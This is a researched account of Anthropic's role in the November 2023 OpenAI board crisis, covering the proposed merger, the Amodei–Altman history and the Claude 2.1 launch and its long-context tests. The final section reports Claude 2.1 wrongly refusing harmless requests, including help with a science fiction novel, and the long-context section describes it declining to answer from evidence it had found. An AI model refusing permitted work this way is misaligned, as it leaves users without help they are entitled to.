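# Anthropic during the OpenAI board crisis and the release of Claude 2.1, November 2023

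## How were Anthropic and OpenAI connected when Altman was fired?

OpenAI and Anthropic are artificial intelligence companies based in San Francisco. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and its chatbot, Claude, competes with OpenAI's ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, with almost no warning to staff or investors. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and late on 21 November the board agreed to take him back. During the crisis, OpenAI's directors briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in charge of both companies. Anthropic released a new model, Claude 2.1, on 21 November, a few hours before the agreement on Altman's return.

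Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research until December 2020. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, had managed teams there, and her husband, Holden Karnofsky, had sat on OpenAI's board. The Amodeis left on bad terms with Altman, and the two sides still disagree about why.

### The break of 2020

The usual explanation is concern about safety, and Fortune (2026) also names concerns about commercialisation and Altman's style of leadership. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people at most intellectual work) for everyone's benefit. In 2019 it set up a profit-making subsidiary and took $1 billion from Microsoft. A year later it began selling access to GPT-3, a language model that Amodei's team had built.

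Amodei put his objection in a long memo during his last weeks at OpenAI. Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal describes the memo in a March 2026 account that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. Amodei wrote that "market companies" such as OpenAI try to do good by building and selling products, while a "public-good company" would do safety research and address the dangers and opportunities of AGI. His ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

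Hagey, who interviewed current and former employees of both companies, also found a good deal of conflict that had little to do with safety. Amodei refused to let Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, work on the language models. Daniela Amodei, who co-led that project, offered to step down rather than accept him. Amodei felt that Altman played down his contributions, and in 2018 he was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were about to meet Barack Obama without him. When Altman promoted Amodei the next year, he assured the board in writing that Amodei would get the same publicity as Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist.

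In 2017, with Elon Musk's funding about to end, OpenAI's leaders discussed raising money from governments in exchange for rights to future AGI. Amodei warned his colleagues by email that the plan would feed an arms race, according to *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, a Chinese digest by 龙 of a September 2026 article by Kevin Roose of The Atlantic. OpenAI told Roose, who interviewed more than 150 people, that it had briefly considered becoming an international project and had never considered selling AGI to any country.

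Two years later, Amodei and Altman clashed over OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. OpenAI's 2018 charter included a "merge and assist" clause, which promised that OpenAI would stop competing with any safety-minded project that came close to AGI first, and would help it instead. Amodei put this clause at the top of his demands for the Microsoft deal. According to a New Yorker investigation quoted at length in the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI #16*, Altman agreed to the demand, but Amodei then found a provision in the deal that let Microsoft block mergers. Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he does not remember this. In Roose's version, as 龙 relates it, Altman told Amodei that Microsoft had refused the term, and Amodei concluded that Altman had either conceded the point or never raised it, and then lied. Both versions seem to rest largely on Amodei's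 recollection. They differ on what Altman said, but in both, Amodei stopped believing him about a safety commitment.

By 2020 Altman and the Amodei siblings distrusted each other. Hagey reports that Altman called the siblings into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it. He named another executive as his source, but when Daniela fetched her, the executive had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having named her. In his own account, which Zvi also quotes, he accused the Amodeis only of "political behavior". Fortune (2025), drawing on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, reports that the siblings described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse".

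量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), a second digest of Roose's article, reports that OpenAI's managers, in turn, suspected Amodei of using safety to gain control over decisions. One former colleague recalled that Amodei presented his opinions as the safer and more moral course so often that anyone who disagreed seemed not to care about safety.

The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* concludes from Hagey's reporting that plenty of evidence supports the safety account, but that slights and power struggles also mattered. That is probably right, though the two are hard to separate. Amodei thought AGI was dangerous, so who controlled it was a safety question for him, and it also affected his own job.

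Accounts differ on the conditions Amodei is said to have set for staying at OpenAI. In Hagey's, Altman came to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, and Amodei answered that he would do so only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. Both digests of Roose give a different condition, that the safety team have a veto over new products. 龙 adds that Amodei expected a refusal and hoped to force a compromise.

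Sutskever gave a third version in a 2023 memo about Altman, writing that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. When lawyers asked him about this in a deposition on 1 October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he said he did not know the precise conditions, but his overall sense was that they were unfair and Altman should have rejected them outright. The three versions may describe demands made at different times, or one negotiation that people remember differently, but in each version the demands would have given Amodei more power.

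A more serious claim surfaced during the board crisis. The New York Times reported that the scientist who left to form Anthropic had first gone to OpenAI's board with other researchers "to try to push Mr. Altman out", and that they resigned after they failed. The newspaper cited three anonymous people it called familiar with the attempt. The programmer Willison (2023) copied the passage to his blog on 22 November, in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*. Neither Hagey's long reconstruction nor either digest of Roose mentions such an approach to the board, so the claim rests on the Times's sources alone. The closest thing to it in the other accounts is the accusation in the conference room, which the Amodeis denied. If the Times's sources were right, Anthropic's founders had asked an earlier OpenAI board to remove Altman three years before the 2023 board fired him.

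Lawyers negotiated the terms of the split, which the departing group called "the divorce". The group could recruit OpenAI staff for a few weeks, but then not for a year, and could take some internal research documents. Neither side would disparage the other in public. In December 2020 Amodei and six others announced their resignations at a company-wide video meeting, and OpenAI cut off their accounts before the meeting ended. Hagey counts nearly a dozen employees who left with the two Amodei siblings.

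### The board and the reason it gave

OpenAI's chief executive answered to the board of a nonprofit, which controlled the subsidiary that built and sold the products. The subsidiary's investors, including Microsoft, had no vote on who ran it. The directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, and they chose their own successors. In June 2025, Fortune still described the nonprofit board as having complete control.

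In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, Brockman (the chair) and Sutskever worked for the company. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. Altman had one vote, and the independent directors could outvote him and Brockman if Sutskever joined them.

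That insider was Sutskever, who testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had been waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Departures in 2023 created that majority. The board stayed at six because the remaining directors could not agree on replacements, one of the disputes Willison highlighted from the Times article.

The only reason the board gave publicly was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications" with the directors, which hindered their work. It gave no examples. Emmett Shear, whom the board made interim chief executive two days later, wrote that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

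Sutskever had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that autumn. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had supplied most of its screenshots. The memo began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Some of its examples were old, including one about Daniela Amodei and Murati and another about Dario Amodei's demands about Brockman, so the case the directors read before they voted included the 2020 quarrel. Sutskever admitted under oath that he had not checked the memo's stories with the other people they named.

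### Anthropic in November 2023

Amodei had first planned a laboratory of about 50 people. By the summer of 2023 Anthropic had about 160 employees, a figure that both 龙 and 量子位 take from Roose. OpenAI had about 770. Anthropic had opened Claude to customers in March 2023 and released Claude 2 in July. It offered a public chat website and a paid interface that let businesses build Claude into their own software.

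Anthropic's money came largely from two of Microsoft's competitors in cloud computing. Amazon announced in September 2023 that it would invest up to $4 billion for a minority stake, starting with $1.25 billion. In October Google, already a shareholder, agreed to invest up to $2 billion, $500 million of it upfront. Microsoft had by then committed about $13 billion to OpenAI. Anthropic was a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. It had promised a growing say in choosing those directors to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had no financial stake in the company.

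### Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner published a paper with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown think tank where she worked. The paper is mainly about statecraft, and its executive summary opens with the question of how policymakers can credibly reveal and assess intentions in AI. The answer it explores is the costly signal, a statement or action that hurts the sender if the sender doesn't follow through. A company that only calls itself careful has not sent a costly signal, since a careless company could use the same words. CSET's one-page version, *Decoding Intentions*, warns that costly signals can be noisy and confuse some audiences, and recommends that policymakers build them into scenario planning and exercises with allies and competitors.

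The trouble came from the paper's case study of private companies. It credited OpenAI with publishing an account of GPT-4's risks, but held that the earlier launch of ChatGPT had overshadowed that signal by setting off a race among competitors. By contrast, Anthropic had a working Claude in 2022 and held it back until another company had released something similar. The paper said this showed a willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to spur. The delay was a costly signal because Anthropic gave up revenue by waiting.

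Anthropic did hold Claude back, but four people told Reuters, in a June 2026 story which Daily Sabah carried as *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, that rumours of Anthropic's chatbot led Altman to order a competing product at top speed. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks after that order.

Within weeks, Altman complained to Toner that the paper criticised OpenAI while praising a competitor, The New York Times reported, and wrote to colleagues that criticism from a director carried particular weight while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended the paper as academic work. She said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman had then lied to other directors to get her off the board. In December 2023, a person familiar with Altman's views had told The New Yorker that he admitted to being "ham-fisted" in trying to remove a director but denied manipulating anyone.

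Sutskever at first took Altman's side. He testified that he remembered the paper praising Anthropic but no longer recalled what it had criticised, and that he had thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish it. He and Altman discussed removing Toner, and he supported the idea at least once, but within weeks he voted with her to dismiss Altman.

In the same deposition, OpenAI's lawyer raised another connection between Toner and Anthropic. Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation co-founded by Karnofsky, who is Daniela Amodei's husband. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of her involvement with the organisation, and nothing in his answers indicates that the connection influenced her vote.

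### The six days

Dates below are in Pacific time. Sutskever first said the merger talks took place on Saturday, then acknowledged that they might have been on Sunday. He was sure they happened before Monday.

| Date | OpenAI's chief executive | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 17 November | Altman, then Murati (interim) | The board dismisses Altman and removes Brockman as chair. Brockman resigns. |
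| Saturday 18 November | Murati | Altman's allies press for his return. The merger talks with Anthropic take place on this day or the next. |
| Sunday 19 November | Murati, then Shear (interim) | Negotiations over Altman's return fail, and the board appoints Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. |
| Monday 20 November | Shear | Microsoft offers jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. More than 700 employees, Sutskever among them, sign a letter threatening to leave. The Information, a technology news site, publishes the first report of the merger talks. |
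| Tuesday 21 November | Shear | Anthropic releases Claude 2.1. Late in the evening OpenAI announces an agreement in principle on Altman's return. |
| Wednesday 22 November | Shear, with Altman due to return | Toner, McCauley and Sutskever are to give up their board seats. D'Angelo stays, and Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers are to join him. Altman formally resumes his post on 29 November. |

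## Did OpenAI's board offer Amodei a merger and the top job, and why did it fail?

OpenAI's directors discussed a merger with Anthropic's leaders on the weekend after they fired Altman, and the plan would have put Amodei in charge. Sutskever and Toner, two of the four directors involved, have both confirmed this, but they disagree about how much the rest of the board wanted the deal. It is also unclear why the talks ended. Sutskever testified that Anthropic raised practical obstacles, but he could not name them.

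### The reports of November 2023

The Information first reported the approach on Monday 20 November. One person with direct knowledge told it that the board had raised a merger with Amodei as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman. Amodei "quickly turned down the CEO offer due to his position at Anthropic". It was not clear whether the merger proposal had led to any serious discussion.

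Reuters soon had two sources. It described them as "briefed on the matter", so they may have heard the story second hand. In *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger*, Dastin and Dugar reported that Amodei had declined both the job and the merger, but they gave no reason for either refusal. OpenAI declined to comment, and D'Angelo did not immediately respond.

Amodei's position at Anthropic, the reason given in the first story, is a good explanation for refusing the job but does little to explain why he would refuse the merger. Without a merger, running OpenAI would have meant leaving the company he had founded for its main competitor. A merger would have spared him that choice, which may be why the directors raised the two ideas together.

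In a newsletter the next day, Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information listed four executives the board had approached about the job: Amodei; Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of the code-hosting site GitHub; Alex Wang, the chief executive of the data company Scale AI; and Shear, who took it on an interim basis. Palazzolo thought Amodei made some sense, given the disputes over safety before the firing, but wrote that the merger idea "didn't get very far". Neither she nor Reuters gave the order of the approaches, so the 2023 reports don't show whether Amodei was the board's first choice or a late one.

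### Sutskever's testimony

Sutskever described the talks under oath in his deposition of 1 October 2025, in little more than a page of the transcript (pages 309 and 310). Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, raised the subject by asking whether any director had received "outreach from Anthropic" in November 2023. Sutskever said he had heard speculation but nothing definitive. She then asked whether he knew of a proposal to merge the companies, and he said he did.

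He did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted Toner, but he said the contact led to "a proposal to be merged with OpenAI and take over its leadership". He remembered two calls. On the first, Toner told the other directors about the proposal. On the second, the directors spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person he could not recall. The leaders expressed "excitement" and discussed the practical challenges they would face.

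Sutskever said he was "very unhappy about it". When Eddy asked why, he said only that he really did not want OpenAI to merge with Anthropic. He said the other directors were "a lot more supportive", but when she asked whether all of them were, he said only that "at the very least, none were unsupportive". He recalled Toner as the most supportive, but could not say for certain whether anyone had argued for the merger. The discussions went on "extremely briefly" and, as he recalled, stopped because of obstacles that Anthropic had raised, though he did not know what they were.

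That is an odd gap for someone who was on the call, though two years had passed. His evidence is strongest on what he knew firsthand, which was that the call took place, that both Amodeis were on it, and that he opposed the idea. He had only Toner's account to the board of who made the first contact, and he was open about not knowing.

OpenAI competes with Anthropic, and in this lawsuit it was defending Altman against criticism from the directors who had fired him. It helped OpenAI to show that those directors had been willing to hand the company to a rival. Sutskever also has a financial stake in OpenAI, which WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* put at about $7 billion in May 2026, and he testified in the deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. But he doesn't seem to have shaped his testimony to suit OpenAI. When Eddy asked about an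 approach by Anthropic, he didn't confirm one, and he stood by having told the board that Altman lied.

### Toner's denial and her own testimony

The deposition became public in early November 2025, and The Information led its story with Anthropic's "excitement". Toner replied on social media that she "wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen" and that she disagreed with Sutskever's recollection that the other directors had supported a merger. Her post confirms that there was a call, but she did not say who had arranged it.

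Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*, which reprints the post, also wrongly states that Sutskever identified Toner as suggesting the merger. He named her as the person in contact with Anthropic and as the most supportive director, but said he did not know which side had proposed it.

Toner gave a fuller account in a recorded deposition. The court played part of it on 7 May 2026 during the Musk trial, the jury trial of the same lawsuit, held in Oakland, California, in April and May. Field and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported her testimony that the board had discussed merging with Anthropic and making Amodei chief executive of OpenAI. She had thought it "an option worth considering", given how hard all the board's choices were. Their short entry does not make clear whether she meant the merger, Amodei's appointment or both.

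Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, an AI-generated summary of a report on AOL, takes her to mean a merger under Amodei, which came up on a late-night call while OpenAI's whole executive team was threatening to resign. It also attributes the phrase "extremely risky" to former directors. The summary is a weak source for exact wording, but better evidence supports its account of a board running out of options.

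Much of that evidence concerns Murati. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that on 16 November the four directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. They were counting on her, but according to Toner, she refused to stay in the post unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and would not tell her team that her complaints had helped to bring it about. "She didn't realize that she was the wind," Toner said. In the early hours of Monday, Murati texted Altman that the directors wanted a new chief executive in place that night, and that it would not be her.

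This sequence makes it unlikely that the directors fired Altman to merge with Anthropic. They had picked an insider to replace him, and Sutskever, whose vote they had needed, disliked the merger as soon as he heard of it. Toner told The Wall Street Journal that December that the directors had wanted to strengthen OpenAI and make it "more able to achieve its mission", as Fortune (2023) relayed.

The other potential witnesses add little about Anthropic. The jury heard McCauley's video testimony on the same day as Toner's, and The Mendocino Voice (2026) covered it at length. McCauley described Altman's resistance to oversight, the board's doubts about his honesty, and reports that he and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup", but the article includes nothing from her about the merger talks. Field's account of Murati's evidence, which draws on 78 text messages between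 her and Altman, doesn't mention the talks either. Neither the 2023 stories nor this trial coverage includes an account from D'Angelo or Amodei.

On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed his claims. Because the case was decided on timing, it did not settle which director was right about who had telephoned whom in November 2023.

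### Where the accounts conflict

| | Press reports, November 2023 | Sutskever, under oath | Toner, in her post and under oath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made first contact? | OpenAI's board | Toner or Anthropic; he did not know which | She did not bring about the call |
| What was the proposal? | The job of chief executive, and possibly a merger | A merger, with Anthropic taking over OpenAI's leadership | The board discussed both a merger and Amodei as chief executive |
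| Who favoured it? | Not reported | The other directors, Toner most of all; he opposed it | "An option worth considering"; she denies that the other directors supported a merger |
| Who ended it? | Amodei, who declined | It lapsed after Anthropic raised practical obstacles | Not covered in the reports of her evidence |

Sutskever remembered the other directors as much more supportive of a merger than he was, but Toner, who was one of them, says they did not support one. Their accounts may differ partly because he hated the idea, so colleagues who were willing to hear Anthropic out could easily have seemed to him to be in favour. His fallback answer, that nobody was "unsupportive", is close to her "worth considering". Still, she rejected his recollection outright, and there is no public record of the call to check it against.

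Sutskever thought the first contact had run through Toner, his fellow director, but Toner denies having made the call happen. Their accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested, since they could both be true if Anthropic or another director proposed the call and Toner only passed on the news. Anonymous sources in 2023 were more definite that OpenAI's board had approached Amodei. That is still the likelier version, because the board needed a chief executive and was asking other people too, but no one has confirmed it under oath.

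The accounts of how the talks ended may also be compatible. "Declined" and "raised practical obstacles" may describe the same answer, first as Anthropic's side would put it and then as the board heard it. Amodei may have refused the job at once and considered the merger a little longer. "Excitement" is harder to reconcile with a quick refusal. It could have been sincere or only politeness at the start of an awkward call, and Sutskever gave no examples of what the Anthropic leaders said.

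### Could a merger have worked?

One argument for a merger came from OpenAI's charter. OpenAI had included the "merge and assist" clause because it worried that a close race to AGI would leave developers too little time for precautions, and Anthropic presented itself as the kind of safety-minded project that OpenAI had promised to help.

But the clause did not require a merger in November 2023. It applies to a project that is ahead of OpenAI, and the charter's example of a trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years. No account of the talks includes a claim that Anthropic was closer to AGI than OpenAI, or that the directors relied on the clause.

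The directors' general duty may have mattered more. Sutskever testified that, at a meeting after the firing, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that it would be consistent. A director who saw the company as a means to the mission could at least consider giving it to safety-minded rivals. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but at that moment his answer was "definitely" no.

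Microsoft was the most obvious obstacle, because of the veto over mergers that Amodei reportedly found in its 2019 deal with OpenAI. In the New Yorker passage that Zvi quotes, Amodei said of the discovery that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". If the veto still applied in 2023, he knew better than most people that Microsoft could stop the deal. It is unclear whether it did, because Microsoft had invested again since 2019. But Microsoft had other leverage. It told Britain's competition regulator that it had been able to "materially influence" OpenAI's policy since 2019, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Partnerships Beyond Control* (2025).

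Anthropic's backers, Amazon and Google, would have further complicated a merger, since both compete with Microsoft. The Nation's *The Antitrust Lessons of the OpenAI Saga*, an opinion article, says that Microsoft's contracts barred OpenAI from working with its rivals. A merged company would have had to reconcile those contracts with Anthropic's own commitments within days. Marketing AI Institute guesses that such investor agreements were the "practical obstacles" Sutskever mentioned. That guess is sensible, but others are just as easy to make. The British regulator opened an inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in late 2023, so a full merger between two leading developers would probably have drawn regulators' attention too. Anthropic also had shareholders, while a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, so lawyers would have had to find a structure that fitted both.

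OpenAI's employees were another likely obstacle. Sutskever was sure that the talks took place before Monday, when staff signed the mass letter threatening to resign, so that letter cannot have been why the talks failed. But the executives' threat came earlier, and Anthropic's leaders had worked with many of these people and could guess how they would react. Amodei had left OpenAI after a bitter quarrel with Altman and Brockman, and the staff were now demanding that both men return. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* notes, in its account of McCauley's testimony, that the firing coincided with a tender offer, an arranged sale of employees' shares. A sudden merger would have put that sale, and the employees' money, in doubt.

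Microsoft was ready to take anyone who left. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the jury that he had wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology", Field and Lopatto reported. Semafor later observed that Microsoft had no vote on Altman's removal but blocked it by threatening to hire him and any employees who wanted to follow. Microsoft could have used the same threat against a merger. Amodei might then have gained OpenAI's models and contracts but lost most of the people who had built the models. That would also have undermined the safety argument for combining the companies, because Altman's new laboratory at Microsoft would have left as many competitors in the race as before.

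## What did Claude 2.1 offer, and how well did its long context work?

Claude 2.1 could take in about 150,000 words at once, twice as many as its predecessor and more than OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. But in an outside test on the day of its release, it often failed to answer a question from a single sentence buried in a long text. About two weeks later, Anthropic showed that adding one line to the prompt fixed nearly all of these failures. The model could evidently find the sentence, but much of the problem was that it declined to base an answer on it.

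### The release of 21 November

A language model's context window is the largest amount of text it can take into account at once. Developers measure it in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. In May 2023, Anthropic expanded Claude's window from 9,000 to 100,000 tokens (*Introducing 100K Context Windows*, 2023). OpenAI passed that in November with GPT-4 Turbo's window of 128,000. Anthropic then doubled Claude's window to 200,000 tokens, or more than 500 pages, with Claude 2.1. *Introducing Claude 2.1* (2023) warned that the longest requests might take a few minutes.

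According to Anthropic's *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix*, the company had already trained Claude 2 to handle 200,000 tokens but had given customers only half of that. It offered the full length in Claude 2.1 without building a new underlying model. Anthropic had also found that its models sometimes missed information in the middle of a long text, and it said the update reduced this problem. In most other respects, Claude 2.1 was similar to Claude 2.

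Two features were mainly for developers. System prompts let them give Claude standing instructions, such as a role to play or a format to follow. Tool use let them describe outside functions, such as a calculator or a database search, and have Claude choose which one a request needed. OpenAI already offered both. In *Introducing Claude 2.1*, Willison (2023) welcomed system prompts, which he had been missing, but noted that only a very limited set of partners could try tool use.

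Claude 2.1 powered the public chat website for both free and paying users, but only Claude Pro subscribers got the full context window there. The Decoder reported at the launch that Claude was available in 95 countries, none of them in the European Union.

Anthropic also cut its prices by about 27%. Claude 2 had cost $11.02 per million tokens of prompt and $32.68 per million tokens of output, according to Anthropic's *Model Pricing* (2023). A later sheet, also titled *Model Pricing*, gives $8 and $24 for Claude 2.1. The later sheet is undated, but its prices fit a remark from the time of the launch, quoted in Durner's *Claude 2.1*, that Anthropic was now 20% cheaper than OpenAI's most powerful models. OpenAI charged $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo, so Claude 2.1 was exactly 20% cheaper. A prompt of 200,000 tokens to Claude 2.1 cost $1.60, and an answer of 1,000 tokens added about two cents.

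| | Claude 2, before the price cut | Claude 2.1 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window, in tokens | 100,000 | 200,000 | 128,000 |
| Approximate length in words | 75,000 | 150,000 | 100,000 |
| Price per million prompt tokens | $11.02 | $8 | $10 |
| Price per million output tokens | $32.68 | $24 | $30 |
| Cost of a prompt that fills the window | $1.10 | $1.60 | $1.28 |

The comparison with OpenAI makes Claude look slightly better than it should, because the two companies divide text into tokens differently. In a quick check on a European regulation, Durner found that Anthropic's method produced about 12% more tokens than OpenAI's for the English text and 18% more for the Italian. He thought this might eliminate Claude's discount, but his figures reduce it to about 10% for English. Claude 2.1's window is still clearly larger than OpenAI's.

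### Fewer false statements

Anthropic's other main claim was that Claude 2.1 made half as many false statements as Claude 2.0. It had asked both models hard factual questions to answer from memory, and scored wrong answers separately from admissions of uncertainty. Naming the wrong city as Bolivia's fifth largest counted as an error, but saying "I'm not sure" did not. Anthropic described the set of questions as large in its announcement, and the appendix gives the number as 150.

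The improvement came at least partly from declining more often. That makes a model more honest without necessarily making it more knowledgeable, as an invented example with 100 questions shows:

| Invented results | Correct | Incorrect | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Newer model | 30 | 20 | 50 |

The newer model makes half as many errors but gets the same number of answers right. It is still more reliable, because 60% of the answers it gives are correct (30 of 50), compared with 43% for the older model (30 of 70). But errors would also have halved if the newer model had declined five of the questions it answered correctly, leaving it with 25 right. Anthropic plotted the real scores in the appendix but did not state in words how many answers were correct.

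Anthropic was more open about this trade-off when it released its next generation of models in March 2024. *The Claude 3 Model Family* explains that models which often admit ignorance make fewer mistakes, but also decline some borderline questions they would have got right. One of its examples is a question that Claude 2.1 declined and Claude 3 Opus, the strongest of the new models, answered correctly. On a set of 100 obscure questions, Opus got 46.5% right, almost twice Claude 2.1's share. Anthropic had chosen those questions to draw dubious answers from the Claude 2 family, which put Claude 2.1 at a disadvantage in the comparison.

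Anthropic reported separate results for questions about documents given to the model. Claude 2.1 gave 30% fewer incorrect answers than its predecessor and was three to four times less likely to wrongly conclude that a document supported a claim. These figures are difficult to interpret because the announcement omits the starting rates. A 30% reduction could mean going from 10 errors in 100 to 7, or from 50 to 35. The announcement also omits how many documents Anthropic used, how long they were, and the appendix's caution that these evaluations were "still in early stages of development".

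Anthropic also gave no figure for the opposite mistake, in which the model fails to recognize that a document supports a claim. A model can make fewer false findings of support simply by requiring more evidence, but it will then miss some true ones.

### Where the long context failed

The entrepreneur Greg Kamradt ran the best-known test of the new context window on 21 November. As he describes in *Needle In A Haystack* (2023), he hid one sentence (the needle) in a long text (the haystack) and asked the model a question that only that sentence answered. He used essays by the investor Paul Graham as the haystack. The needle was a statement that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day.

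Kamradt used 35 text lengths, from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens, and put the needle at 35 depths in each, from the top to the bottom. The depths were closer together near the two ends. GPT-4 graded the answers. His slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, show the results for all 1,225 combinations. At Anthropic's list price, the prompts alone would have cost nearly $1,000.

Claude 2.1 found the needle almost every time when it was at the very beginning or very end of the text, but elsewhere it had trouble as the text got longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's best Claude 2.1 feature suffers the same fate as GPT-4 Turbo* reported the first failures at about 24,000 tokens, just under an eighth of the window. Above about 90,000 tokens, recall fell sharply, especially for needles in the middle and lower parts of the text. The Decoder concluded that the long window was basically useless for work that had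 to be reliable, and advised readers to give models pieces of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens instead.

OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which had a smaller context window, had done better on this test two weeks earlier. Kamradt tested it on 8 November with a coarser grid of 15 lengths and 15 depths, up to its limit of 128,000 tokens. Its recall began to decline only above 73,000 tokens, mainly when the needle was 10% to 50% of the way through the text.

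However, the test was narrow and unlike ordinary use, because it asked Claude to find advice about a sandwich in essays about start-ups. Durner pointed out that ignoring irrelevant text could be useful in other kinds of work. He also objected that no person had checked GPT-4's marking. The wording may have hurt Claude's results too, because Kamradt's question asked for the most fun thing to do in San Francisco, while the needle named the best thing to do.

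### Anthropic's one-line fix

Anthropic replied in early December. It ended the prompt with the start of Claude's answer, "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:". A language model writes by continuing the text it has so far, and the obvious way to continue this line is to quote a sentence from the document. Willison (2023) noted on 6 December, in *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*, that Claude 2.1's score rose from 27% to 98% with this change.

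Anthropic attributed the failures to the model's reluctance to answer, an explanation covered most fully in The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context "prompt hack" shows the weirdness of LLMs*. To reduce inaccuracies, Anthropic had trained Claude 2.1 on complex, realistic questions about long documents, and the model had learned not to answer when a document contained too little evidence. It treated a stray sentence as too little. When Anthropic's researchers planted a line in a legal text declaring 21 November "National Needle Hunting Day", Claude 2.1 would not accept that the holiday existed. On this account, the failures in Kamradt's test were a side effect of the same caution that had improved the model's document scores.

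The fix is strong evidence that Claude 2.1 could find the sentence, because no choice of opening words could have made it quote a sentence it couldn't retrieve. But a tendency to ignore out-of-place sentences doesn't fully explain the failures. That tendency should have affected short texts too, and Kamradt's failures depended heavily on length and position. The added line also changed the task from answering a question to picking out a sentence, and it improved results even for sentences that belonged in the text. Probably a needle deep inside a long text had less influence on the model's output, and training had made the model less likely to answer from weak evidence.

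The added line also presupposes that the document contains a relevant sentence, as it always did in the test that produced the 98% score. When the answer is missing, the same line could lead the model to quote something irrelevant or make something up, which Anthropic had trained it not to do. The 98% doesn't measure how often that happens, which a customer searching a contract for a clause that may not exist would need to know.

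The Decoder doubted whether the added line would work outside the cases Anthropic had tested. Anthropic partly addressed this in March 2024, when it published results from a more varied test for Claude 3, with 30 different needles and a second haystack of Wikipedia articles and legal, financial and medical documents. It kept a version of the line, which it said "improves recall by reducing refusals". Claude 2.1 found 94.5% of the needles overall and 92.7% at 200,000 tokens. At that length it did slightly better than two of the three Claude 3 models, while the third, Opus, found 98.3%. The results show that Claude 2.1 could retrieve many kinds of sentence, but Anthropic published no scores for this test without the line, so it is unclear how much the line helped.

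Customers still had to know the trick. Anthropic had been giving similar advice since September, when *Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (2023) recommended having Claude extract relevant quotations before it answered. Arize, which sells AI evaluation software, ran the test on several leading models and also found, in *The Needle In a Haystack Test*, that tiny differences in a prompt could change the results drastically. Kamradt's chart therefore fairly showed what customers got by asking a plain question, but it was a poor guide to what the model could do with a better prompt.

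By 2025 the newest long-context models accepted millions of tokens and had near-perfect scores on needle tests. But *Context Rot*, a study of 18 models by the database company Chroma, found that models still became less reliable as inputs grew, even on simple tasks. A newer study, summarised in The Prompt Index's *Long-Context Reality Check*, hid several facts in text from Balzac's novels and found that reliability still depended on where the facts appeared and whether the model was told not to make things up.

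### Refusing harmless requests

Users also complained that Claude 2.1 refused harmless requests on ethical grounds, and Anthropic's own figures support this. In March 2024, Anthropic reported that Claude 2.1 wrongly refused 35.1% of the prompts in XSTest, a public set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones in wording or subject, compared with 9% for Claude 3 Opus. To guide its work on the Claude 3 models, the company had also used customer feedback to collect harmless requests that Claude 2.1 tended to refuse. In one published example, Claude 2.1 refused on ethical grounds to help with a science fiction novel, while Opus outlined the plot.

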